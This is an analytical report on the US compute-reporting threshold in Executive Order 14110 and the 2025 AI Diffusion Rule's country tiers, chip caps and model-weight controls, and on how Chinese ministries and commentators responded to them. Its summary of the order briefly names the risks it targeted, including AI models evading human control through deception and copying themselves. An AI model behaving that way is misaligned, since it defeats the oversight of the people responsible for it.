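# Chinese official and expert reactions to US compute thresholds and the AI Diffusion Rule

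## What the two American rules required

The United States regulated compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, in two steps. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report very large training runs to the US government. On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. This export control regulation sorted countries into groups with different access to advanced AI chips. The Biden administration presented both measures as protecting safety and security, while China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries attacked the country groups as a ranking of nations. The dispute is over which description fits and whether the rules set up a lasting compute hierarchy, in which Washington decides how much compute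 each country may have.

### The duty to report under Executive Order 14110

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is 36 pages long and also covers jobs, privacy and civil rights. Its compute thresholds are in section 4.2, where Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to instruct the Commerce Secretary to collect information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception.

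Nobody can apply a definition like that with confidence to a model still in training, so the order also contains numbers. They count operations. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part, and the training compute of a model is the total of such steps over the whole run. Steps on whole numbers count too. Until the Commerce Secretary settled on other technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to:

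- any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros);
- any model whose training relied mainly on biological sequence data and took more than 10^23 operations;
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with links of over 100 gigabits a second between its machines and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations a second for AI training.

A developer above the model thresholds had to report its current and planned training activities, who owned and held the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), and how it protected both the training and the weights against intruders. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, which are organised attempts to find a system's flaws. Until the government issued guidance on these tests, the results had to include anything the company had learned about the model's usefulness for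 biological weapons, its ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and the possibility that it could copy itself. The owner of a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power.

The reporting requirement did not limit the size of training runs. A company could report a run of 10^26 operations and then start one ten times larger. In *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), a set of notes by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre observed that developers did not need regulatory approval before releasing a model, and that the order did not say what would happen if officials found a company's precautions inadequate. The requirement also applied only to those within reach of US law, so a Chinese laboratory training a model in China on its own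 machines did not have to report its runs, whatever their size.

A separate instruction covered foreign developers. Using emergency powers against malicious hacking, Biden told the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. The companies would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity, giving at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Foreign firms reselling American cloud services would have to supply the same information. The Commerce Department published its proposed rule in January 2024. Tim Fist, another of the CNAS commentators, put the American share of the cloud market at 70 per cent or more, so Washington could have learned from the reports about much of the compute that foreign developers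 rented. The instruction did not tell cloud companies to turn large customers away.

### How much computing 10^26 operations is

The figure means little without chips and days attached. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models when Biden signed the order, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, a common number format in training. Real training runs get less, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If 40 per cent of the peak is useful work, each chip contributes about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and the sum is short:

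10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

That is about 116 days of continuous training on 25,000 chips, assuming steady utilisation, no lost days and 16-bit arithmetic throughout. Fist's estimate is lower, at roughly 2 million chip-days. He equated the cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second with around 50,000 of the best chips of 2023, and estimated that they could complete a 10^26 run in about 40 days at 30 per cent utilisation. His figure implies a peak of 2 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, which an H100 reaches only with less precise 8-bit arithmetic. On either estimate, reaching the 10^26 threshold in 2023 was a project for a company with tens of thousands of top-end chips.

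The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. At the same 4 × 10^14 operations a second, reaching it takes about 2,900 chip-days, or a month on 100 chips, which a well-funded university could manage.

The cloud instruction also had a gap. Under its interim definition, a foreign customer's run counted only if it both exceeded 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. Fist pointed out that a customer could avoid a report by using a smaller cluster for longer. By his estimate of chip speed, the cluster in the 25,000-chip run has half the threshold capacity, so a cloud company renting it to a foreign customer would have had nothing to report, even though an American developer using the same machines would have had to report the model.

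According to Scharre, officials chose the threshold of 10^26 operations to cover future systems but not existing ones. Leaked information indicated that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most powerful model in use, was trained with around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The compute used to train large models was doubling roughly every ten months, so a fivefold increase would take about two years.

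### Three groups of countries

The Diffusion Rule concerned goods, unlike the 2023 order, which concerned information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and added more destinations a year later. In the January 2025 rule, BIS extended the licence requirement for these chips to every country and then relaxed it by destination, creating three groups that commentators called tiers.

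The top tier consisted of the United States and eighteen others: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies based there could keep buying chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on or rent them out for forbidden purposes. To qualify for the tier, BIS said, a country needed government measures against the diversion of advanced technology and an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. The first test concerns customs enforcement and record-keeping, but the second concerns political alignment, and anyone who reads the tiers as a ranking can cite it from the agency's own explanation.

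The bottom group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Law firms' lists of these countries differ slightly. Linklaters' *From Chips to AI Models* includes Cyprus and omits Nicaragua, while Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* does the reverse. The rule made almost no difference to direct chip sales to this group, because BIS kept its existing presumption of denial, under which it would refuse an application unless the applicant could show good reason.

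All other countries fell into a middle tier. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary published the same day as the rule, singled out India and the many NATO members in this tier. Based on the BIS list, 19 of NATO's 32 members were in it, including Poland and Portugal.

The rule treated companies according to where they were headquartered as well as where they operated. A Chinese firm's data centre in Malaysia counted as Chinese, and a Brazilian firm's subsidiary in Germany did not get German terms. The rule also covered chips that had never been in the United States if their makers had used certain American technology or software. A factory in Taiwan would have needed American permission to sell such chips to a buyer in Brazil. Lawyers call it extraterritorial jurisdiction when a country applies its rules to dealings between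 parties abroad. Chinese officials call the American practice "long-arm jurisdiction".

### What the middle tier could buy

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 15,800. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, expressed the main limits as numbers of chips.

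| Route for a buyer in the middle tier | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap after an agreement with Washington | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Validated company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Validated company, per country, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

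Small orders needed no licence and did not count against the country's cap. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders, especially those from universities and hospitals, to fall into this category. Larger orders needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. The cap was a cumulative total for three years. Chips that a country had imported before 2025 did not count towards it, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. A government could double its cap by aligning its policies on export control, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

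Middle-tier countries could obtain the most compute through approved companies. A firm based in one of these countries could apply to become a National Validated End User, which gave it a separate allocation in each country where it was approved. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a page of guidance for exporters, confirms that these allocations did not count toward the country caps and that several validated companies could operate in the same country. On paper, a middle-tier country therefore had no fixed limit on its total compute, provided enough of its companies qualified.

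The conditions for becoming a validated company were demanding. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the operative text that lists them. A company had to meet the security standards for sensitive US government cloud systems, account to BIS twice a year for its chips, and supply a list of its data centre's customers. It had to show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies in China or the other barred countries. Its government also needed an arrangement with Washington, and the company could lose its status if either side withdrew. A middle-tier firm that wanted American chips in quantity therefore had to keep Chinese chips out of its supply chain, which went further than preventing American chips from leaking to China.

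Companies from the top tier could apply for a Universal authorisation, which let them build data centres in the middle tier without a separate licence for each. They had to keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could place no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that tier. American companies, including cloud companies, had to meet the same limits and also keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. None of these limits had an expiry date.

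Fifty thousand H100s, the default allocation for a middle-tier country, would reach 10^26 operations in 58 days if gathered in one place and run at the rate assumed above. Such a country could therefore have trained a model above the 2023 reporting threshold without exceeding its cap. BIS wrote that the allocation would let users "develop any AI models short of the frontier". It set the separate company allocations to match clusters "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" what it thought the most advanced models would require. That benchmark grew eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, while the country cap stayed the same. A whole country's default allocation was a quarter larger than one such cluster at the start, but would have been less than a sixth of one by 2027. A country with no validated companies and no agreement with Washington would, by design, have fallen further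 behind the frontier each year. BIS planned to review the allocations annually and set none beyond 2027, so it is unclear from the rule how long this would have continued.

### The licence for model weights

The Diffusion Rule also restricted trained models. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced a new export control on the weights of closed models, which developers keep private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. A company based in the top tier could still move such weights to its own secure facilities anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS would apply a presumption of denial to recipients based outside the top tier. The control also covered closed models that foreign developers had trained abroad on the controlled chips. The rule did not restrict ordinary use over the internet, so a firm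 in Jakarta could send questions to the most advanced American model but could not hold a copy of it.

Open weights, which anyone can download, were exempt at any size. They also raised the threshold for closed models. A closed model needed no licence, even above 10^26 operations, if its training had taken less compute than it would take to match the best open model then available. The open model did not have to be American, so a sufficiently strong open release from a Chinese company would have loosened the American control. According to the Carnegie Endowment, no existing model met the threshold for a licence in January 2025.

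BIS chose 10^26 because weaker models were already in storage around the world, which made a control on them pointless, and because government experts expected the next generation to be markedly more dangerous. It treated compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. (A later American order, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, identifies frontier models by testing their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.)

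Both rules used the 10^26 threshold, but for different purposes. In 2023, a developer that crossed it had to report to the US government, on the same terms as every other company under American jurisdiction, but faced no limits on what it did with the model. Under the 2025 rule, the weights of a closed model above the threshold could not leave the country without a licence or an exemption, and whether a foreign company could expect to receive them depended on where it was headquartered. The country caps on chips did not use the threshold. A Chinese complaint about "the compute threshold" may therefore concern the reporting duty, the export controls on weights or, loosely, the country caps, and an objection to one does not necessarily apply to the others.

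### Dates

The order and the rule coexisted for one week. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration dropped it two days before the deadline, so the country caps never took effect. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS, which had written the tiers, objected that they would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

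- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with the 10^26 reporting threshold.
- **13 January 2025:** BIS issues the Diffusion Rule, which the Federal Register publishes on 15 January.
- **20 January 2025:** President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, through the order in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
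- **13 May 2025:** The Commerce Department announces the rescission of the Diffusion Rule and tells its officials not to enforce it. As Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) noted, the formal notice and a replacement rule were still to come.

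## Chinese reactions to the 10^26 reporting threshold, 2023–2024

No Chinese official is known to have criticised the 10^26 reporting threshold, and no Chinese analyst is known to have called it a hierarchy. Chinese commentators criticised the order that contained it, but on other grounds. The Foreign Ministry's first known response to any part of the order came in January 2024, after the US government proposed that American cloud companies identify foreign customers who train AI models on their machines.

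### The week after the signing

Biden signed the order on Monday, 30 October 2023. The Chinese Foreign Ministry briefs the press on most working days and posts English transcripts. It posted one for each day from 31 October to 3 November, all titled *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference* with the date. None contains any reference to the order, artificial intelligence, or the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November with a Chinese delegation present.

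Reporters are partly responsible for this gap. Correspondents from Bloomberg, Reuters and AFP asked about Myanmar, Gaza, Sri Lanka's debts and a kidnapping in Manila, but nobody asked about the order, and Wang did not bring it up himself. He did criticise Western governments on other subjects, using phrases that are standard in Chinese diplomacy. On 31 October he accused Canada of "overstretching the concept of national security" because it had banned the Chinese app WeChat from government phones. On 3 November he made the same accusation against the United States over sanctions on Chinese companies, and told Washington to respect the Cuban people's "right to development".

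Chinese officials' statements about AI that month were conciliatory. Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session in Bletchley. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reported in *AI Safety in China #4* that he called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have a larger voice in its governance, and that China signed the summit's declaration. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* also presented the delegation's message as a call for cooperation. Wu's request on behalf of developing countries was about representation, not American reporting rules.

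On 15 November, Presidents Xi Jinping and Biden met in San Francisco and agreed to set up government talks on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #5* noted that AI came first among the areas of cooperation in the Chinese summary of the meeting and third in the American one. Nine days later, Chinese officials briefed foreign journalists on China's plan for global AI governance. According to Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"*, Liu Bochao of the industry ministry told them he hoped the two countries would "deepen exchanges and cooperation" on AI.

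### Global Times on the order

The press was less restrained. The most detailed Chinese reaction from that week is *Biden signs executive order on AI regulation* (2023), published on 31 October in the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper that belongs to the Communist Party's People's Daily. In its headline, Chinese experts warned the United States against politicising technology. The newspaper is a useful guide to what the party press considers worth attacking, but it does not speak for the government as a ministry does.

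Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, focused on the White House's promise that a further document would "direct actions to counter adversaries' military use of AI". He said that any industry can use AI, including the military, and took the special mention of adversaries as a sign of what worried the administration. He also contrasted Washington's vow to keep leading in AI with China's regulations on generative AI, which he said stressed benefiting the public and preventing risks.

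Liu Gang, an economist who directs the Nankai Institute of Economics, was milder. He described both countries' rules as "just a form of general guidance", since neither had yet defined problems such as monopolies among AI platforms. He added that the law should also restrain users, because people cause some of the problems attributed to the technology. His comments don't suggest that he thought the American order differed in character from the Chinese regulation, which had taken effect in August.

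The article attributes its harshest judgements to unnamed sources. "Chinese observers" called the American rules narrow-minded and liable to turn AI into a political tool. Analysts warned that Washington might politicise AI, citing the damage it had already done to the semiconductor market through chip export controls, which it had tightened two weeks earlier. The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, the only institution in the article to allege a breach of international trade rules, was also talking about chips.

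Global Times covers the reporting requirement in one neutral sentence, summarizing the White House's announcement that developers of risky systems would have to share their safety test results. It omits the 10^26 figure and discusses computing power only in describing China's plan to raise national capacity above 300 exaflops (3 × 10^20 operations a second) by 2025. Global Times does not compare that target with the order's reporting threshold for a single American cluster, which is nominally a third as large, though the two figures may count operations at different precision.

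### The cloud proposal of January 2024

The order's instruction on foreign cloud customers also drew no official comment until the Commerce Department turned it into a draft regulation, which it released on 26 January 2024 and formally published on 29 January. Rozen and Hawkins (2024) reported for Bloomberg, in *Biden administration wants cloud providers like Amazon and Microsoft to investigate*, that cloud companies would have to disclose foreign customers' names and internet addresses and report suspicious activity.

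The draft went beyond disclosure. The law firm Simpson Thacher's *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing "Know Your Customer" and Reporting Requirements* (2024) drew attention to "special measures" with which BIS could prohibit cloud services to particular foreign countries or persons, or attach conditions to them. Tim Fist of CNAS explained in Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024) that the draft carried out two executive orders. The power to cut customers off derives from an order Trump issued in 2021, during his first term, and the reports on large training runs derive from Biden's AI order.

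Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the purpose differently to different audiences. At a public event on 26 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Wants Cloud Firms to Report Foreign Users Building AI* (2024), she spoke of being told whenever a "non-US entity" trained a large language model on an American cloud, and named no country. She was blunter with Reuters, and GZERO Media's *Enter the cloud wars* quotes her as wanting to keep "non-state actors or China or folks who we don't want" from training models on American clouds. She reasoned that because the United States already controlled exports of advanced chips, and American data centres held the same chips, her department had to consider "closing down that avenue for potential malicious activity".

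Under a reporting requirement alone, Chinese developers could have kept renting US computing power. But Raimondo described the proposal as a step towards stopping them, and Chinese commentators believed her.

### The Foreign Ministry's reply

At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 29 January 2024, a Bloomberg correspondent asked Wang Wenbin to comment on the proposal, saying that Washington could use the requirements to "choke off a major avenue" to the servers that Chinese firms needed for AI. According to the ministry's transcript, Wang replied that AI development and governance affected the future of humanity and required a coordinated response, "not decoupling, severing of chains or fence-building". He urged the United States to respect the market economy and fair competition, to stop acting against the laws of scientific and technological progress, and to create good conditions for international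 cooperation on AI.

This was mild by the ministry's standards. Wang did not accuse Washington of overstretching national security, as he had over the sanctions in November, and he did not mention hegemony or developing countries. "Fence-building" is an objection to exclusion, so it fits a measure that might shut Chinese firms out of American data centres. It would make little sense as a description of a requirement that American companies report to their own government.

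Two days earlier, the Global Times' Chinese-language website published Zhao (2024), *针对中国?美政府被曝将要求美企确定外国实体是否访问美云数据中心来训练AI模型*, whose headline begins by asking whether the proposal is "aimed at China". The article summarises the Reuters interview and then quotes much stronger language from another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, who called American policy economic bullying that deprived people in emerging and developing countries of the right to pursue a happy life. But Mao was speaking about chip export controls on 8 January, almost three weeks before the draft appeared. Her remarks show that the ministry was presenting those controls as an injury to the developing world a year before the Diffusion Rule, but they are not evidence of its view of the cloud proposal, let alone the 10^26 threshold.

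Zhao relied on an American, Carl Szabo, for direct criticism of the proposal. Szabo, general counsel of the technology trade association NetChoice, had told Reuters that the Commerce Department was carrying out an "illegal" order and that making companies report foreign training runs could impede international cooperation. He objected to compulsory reporting itself, but he was defending American companies from their own government, and his complaint had nothing to do with a ranking of nations.

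### "Hegemony" and "misfire"

Chinese analysts went further than the ministry. On 30 January, the Russian state outlet Sputnik International republished a Global Times article on the proposal as *New US Restrictions on AI Another 'China Watch' Operation, Show Tech Hegemony* (2024), which includes comments from three people.

Wang Peng, the researcher who had commented on the order in October, now said that the United States hoped to use blockades to restrict China's technological development and keep its own "sci-tech hegemony", but also recognised that it needed to cooperate with China. He expected some effect on Chinese AI, but only in the short term, and advised China to rely on its own data and computing power. Zhang Xiaorong, who heads a technology research institute in Beijing, thought that losing foreign customers could mean losing business opportunities around the world. An unnamed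 chip industry insider in Shenzhen accused Washington of "hegemonic thinking" and of contradicting itself, because Foreign Minister Wang Yi and the American national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had agreed that weekend to hold the first government talks on AI in the spring.

The word "hegemony" brings these comments closer to the idea of a compute hierarchy than anything Chinese commentators are known to have said in October. But they still describe a contest between two powers, in which the stronger obstructs its rival. Nobody in the article claimed that Washington was deciding how much computing power the rest of the world could have. The article's figures hardly suggest a steep hierarchy either, since they put the US share of global computing power in 2022 at 34 per cent and China's at 33 per cent. However, these shares cover computing in general and are a poor guide to who held the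 best chips for training AI.

In a commentary published on 4 February on 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, and titled in English translation *A "misfire" AI ban*, a commentator doubted that the measure would have much effect. The commentator reasoned that Chinese AI developers mostly rented from Chinese cloud companies, and that those with foreign subsidiaries that used American clouds had spread their business among several suppliers. Hanna Dohmen, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarised the commentary in a newsletter from the centre's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO, 2024) and cautioned that it was one person's view.

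The commentator also conceded that China could not make the most advanced chips, which weakens the argument. A developer who moves from an American cloud to a Chinese one still needs chips, and American export controls limited which ones the Chinese cloud could buy. Renting abroad was most valuable to the companies training the largest models, and it continued. In May 2026, Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the cloud as a largely unregulated channel through which China obtained computing power, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to around 2,300 advanced chips. It was therefore wrong to call the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal a "ban", since Chinese developers kept their access for at least two more years.

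### The number itself

On 9 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). Companies would report every quarter. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the draft kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for models and extended the reports to plans for the following six months. It also raised the minimum link speed for clusters from the order's 100 gigabits a second to 300.

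The draft dealt almost entirely with the threshold, so it gave Chinese commentators an obvious occasion to criticize the threshold as an instrument of American dominance, if they saw it that way. The only known Chinese coverage is a news item by Sun (2024), *U.S. Proposes New Reporting Requirements for AI Developers and Cloud Providers*, on the English site of the Chinese technology publication TMTPost. It relayed the American explanation that the reports would help make AI secure and resilient against cyberattacks. No official Chinese reply is known.

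Academic writing from the period criticises US policy more broadly. *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* (Liu 2024), published in the Beijing journal *Contemporary International Relations*, examines Biden's technology strategy towards China. The "tiered" character in the title refers to how the administration staggered its goals, methods and tools, not to a ranking of countries. Liu Jin, a doctoral student at Nankai University, counted "hegemonic thinking" among the strategy's defects, along with costs that increasingly outweighed the benefits. The abstract mentions neither the order nor a compute threshold. Nor does the abstract of *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (Lu and Cai 2025), which follows American AI policy from Trump's first term through Biden's presidency to Trump's second.

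Chinese lawyers and engineers write a great deal that is never indexed or translated into English, so a discussion of the *suanli yuzhi* (算力阈值, "compute threshold") in Biden's order may well exist in a law journal or on social media. The lack of known reactions is weaker evidence of indifference than an explicit statement would be, but it is enough to rule out a visible campaign by the Chinese government against the threshold.

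### Why access drew a reply and reporting did not

The Foreign Ministry has not explained the difference, so any account of it is an inference. The most likely explanation is that the two measures affected different people. The reporting requirement applied to companies under American jurisdiction, and the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* confirms that the September 2024 draft covered only "covered U.S. persons". A laboratory in Beijing lost nothing when an American competitor filed a report, but the cloud proposal could have put that laboratory's name in an American government file and later led to the loss of its cloud account.

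In April 2023, six months before the order, the ministry's Mao Ning responded to possible American restrictions in cloud computing by saying that China opposed "unreasonably suppressing Chinese companies", as Global Times' *US containment of China's technology rise spreads to cloud computing* reported. Her complaint, like Wang's about sanctions in November, was about harm to Chinese firms.

China's domestic rules may also have discouraged Beijing from criticizing the US reporting requirement. Concordia AI pointed out that China already had systems for registering algorithms and reviewing their security, though these did not focus on the dangers of the most advanced models. Since Beijing made its own developers register, it would have had trouble arguing that Washington had no right to ask US developers for information.

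Access cannot be the whole explanation, because the order included the instruction on foreign cloud customers from the first day and the ministry ignored that too. By late January, the Commerce Department had produced a draft that included a power of refusal, Raimondo had named China, and a reporter had asked the ministry a direct question. Wang might have criticised the reporting threshold if someone had asked about it on 31 October, so his silence that week is weak evidence of whether Beijing accepted it.

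Diplomatic caution before the San Francisco summit is a weaker explanation. The ministry attacked American sanctions on 3 November, when both governments were already preparing for the meeting. Wang also answered the cloud question in January, before the first AI talks. The upcoming talks may explain his restrained tone, but they did not keep the ministry quiet.

For comparison, Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that lets developers voluntarily submit advanced models for government review before release. Fudan University's *The Boundaries of "Voluntary"* (2026), published five days later, attributed the order's 30-day limit on reviews to American politics. It said that earlier drafts had allowed longer reviews and that some in the technology sector had feared delays would slow the country's leading models.

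## What the Foreign and Commerce Ministries said about the country tiers

The Diffusion Rule drew a quick official response from China, unlike the 2023 order. The Commerce Ministry condemned the rule on 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued it. The Foreign Ministry followed on 14 January, when a reporter from the state news agency China News Service opened the daily briefing with a question about it. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson talked about trade and did not mention the grouping of countries, while the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson accused Washington of ranking them.

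### The Commerce Ministry's case

The fullest English version of the Commerce Ministry's statement appeared that night in Global Times' *China firmly opposes US new AI export control rules* (2025). The unnamed spokesperson said the rule tightened controls on AI chips and "model parameters" (the model weights), expanded long-arm jurisdiction and hindered third parties "engaging in normal trade with China". According to the spokesperson, the Biden administration had rushed the rule out even though American technology companies and trade associations had urged officials to stop. The spokesperson called it an abuse of export controls and a "blatant violation of international multilateral trade rules" that would hurt businesses everywhere, including in the United States, and said China would take unspecified "necessary measures".

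Of these complaints, the one about third parties has the most support in the rule's text. It also mattered more to China than the tighter chip controls, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already refused almost all direct sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers. The United States had previously claimed control over foreign-made chips only when they were bound for certain groups of countries. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) replaced those groups with the word "worldwide". A company applying for validated status had to tell BIS about its business with government and military organisations in the barred countries, including direct sales and contracts. Private manufacturers abroad could receive controlled chips for production work without a licence, but only if the finished goods went to customers outside those countries. Together with the ban on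 validated companies depending on Chinese hardware, these terms gave a data centre company in India or Brazil a reason to limit its dealings with China, even those that involved no American chips.

The two governments disagreed about whether such dealings were "normal trade". BIS cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in unrestricted countries to buy controlled chips, so it treated third countries as a possible route for diversion. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson did not address those reports.

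The charge about trade rules is harder to assess because the spokesperson named no treaty. The spokesperson most likely meant the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which bans most quantitative limits on exports and requires members to treat one another equally. A chip quota for Poland and none for Germany is hard to reconcile with either obligation. But the agreement also contains an exception for essential security interests, and Washington has long maintained that each government judges for itself when to invoke it. China had an arguable legal case, but any violation was less clear than "blatant" implies.

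As for haste, the rule took effect on the day BIS issued it, and BIS accepted public comments until 15 May, so companies could comment formally only on a finished rule. The White House said officials had spent ten months discussing the policy with industry, members of Congress and foreign partners. American companies, including Nvidia, did object strongly, as the spokesperson said.

### The Foreign Ministry's case

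Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson, first referred the reporter to the Commerce Ministry's response and repeated several of its charges. He then made a broader argument, which the ministry published in English in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). It has four premises:

1. AI is "humanity's common asset".
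2. The United States "chooses to split the world into tiers", giving access to countries that are "close" and barring "the rest".
3. It does this to maintain its supremacy, and its "real purpose" is to stop China and other developing countries from exercising their right to advance by themselves.
4. The result would be "another development divide".

The claim that AI is a common asset is a value judgement, so the rule's text cannot confirm or refute it. BIS accepted part of the idea, writing that the world could not realise the full economic and social benefits of advanced AI unless approved organisations outside the United States could obtain large quantities of chips or the models themselves. But sharing a technology's benefits does not make it common property. Companies design, manufacture and sell AI chips for profit, and Beijing does not treat its own companies' chips as the property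 of humanity. Guo's premise is more persuasive for scientific knowledge and for models that anyone can download, and BIS did not restrict open weights.

The text partly supports Guo's description of the tiers. One of BIS's two tests for the top tier concerned common interests with the United States, and the White House was more explicit, describing the favoured partners' technology ecosystems as "aligned with the national security and foreign policy interests of the United States". However, BIS also required measures against diversion, and it gave no country-by-country findings to show how much each test had counted. A military alliance with the United States was not enough to qualify, since more than half of NATO's members were in the middle tier.

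His remark about barring "the rest" misdescribes the rule. The Global Times report, drawing on Reuters, said about 120 countries faced caps. Only the arms-embargoed countries and Macau faced a general presumption of refusal. The error may come partly from the translation. *China voices opposition to US new export rules* (Mo, 2025), an article in the state-owned China Daily, translated the same passage without mentioning barring. In that version, the United States was "imposing hierarchy in the AI field based on countries' proximity with Washington" to maintain its "hegemony". This is the closest official Chinese language to the idea of a compute hierarchy, although the ministry's own translators chose "tiers" and "supremacy".

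The premise about motive combines an aim that Washington declared with one that it did not. The declared aim was to stay ahead in AI. BIS wrote that American security depended on keeping "technological leadership in the global AI industry". The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" and promoted the arrangements for validated companies as a way of "keeping frontier training at home". "Supremacy" is a stronger word than "leadership", since a country can lead without controlling what others may buy, but Washington did use such control to protect its lead.

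Guo alleged the other motive, depriving developing countries of progress. The rule does not state this motive, and BIS claimed the opposite, affirming the American commitment to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and suggesting that AI tutors could widen access to education. Governments rarely publish hostile motives, so these statements prove little, and the rule's design is better evidence. If the purpose was to hold poorer countries back, it is hard to see why BIS exempted their universities' small orders from licensing or did not restrict online access to American models. BIS was willing to keep most countries from reaching the AI frontier to protect security and an American lead. That is a serious restriction, but its purpose differs from the one Guo alleged.

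The prediction of a development divide came one day after the rule was issued, and the caps never took effect. The prediction had some basis, because all nineteen countries in the top tier, including the United States, have high-income economies. Developing countries would have had to work within the caps or qualify for exceptions. But the much larger middle tier also included wealthy countries such as Singapore, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and the agency did not use income to assign tiers. How much developing countries would have lost depends on how many chips they were likely to buy.

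Guo's phrase "developing countries, including China" also groups China with countries in a very different position. At the same briefing, he called China both the world's second largest economy and the biggest developing country. A Kenyan university could have placed a small chip order without a licence, while a Chinese university could expect a refusal, as it could before the rule. Including China let Guo present a dispute between two technological rivals as one between the United States and the developing world.

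Guo's argument does not depend on his accusation about motive. If every country should be able to benefit from AI, and Washington made access depend partly on political alignment, then a country subject to a cap has a grievance even if American officials sincerely feared diversion. To answer it, Washington would have to show that the danger was great enough to justify the conditions and that alignment was a reasonable way to judge that danger. Guo did not discuss the danger, including the biological weapons and cyberattacks that BIS gave as its reason for controlling advanced models.

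Neither ministry's spokesperson called the tiers permanent in January 2025, so the claim that the American rules fixed a permanent hierarchy goes further than what either ministry said. Accusing the United States of trying to "maintain its supremacy" implies a lasting ambition, but not that the country groups or their quotas would last.

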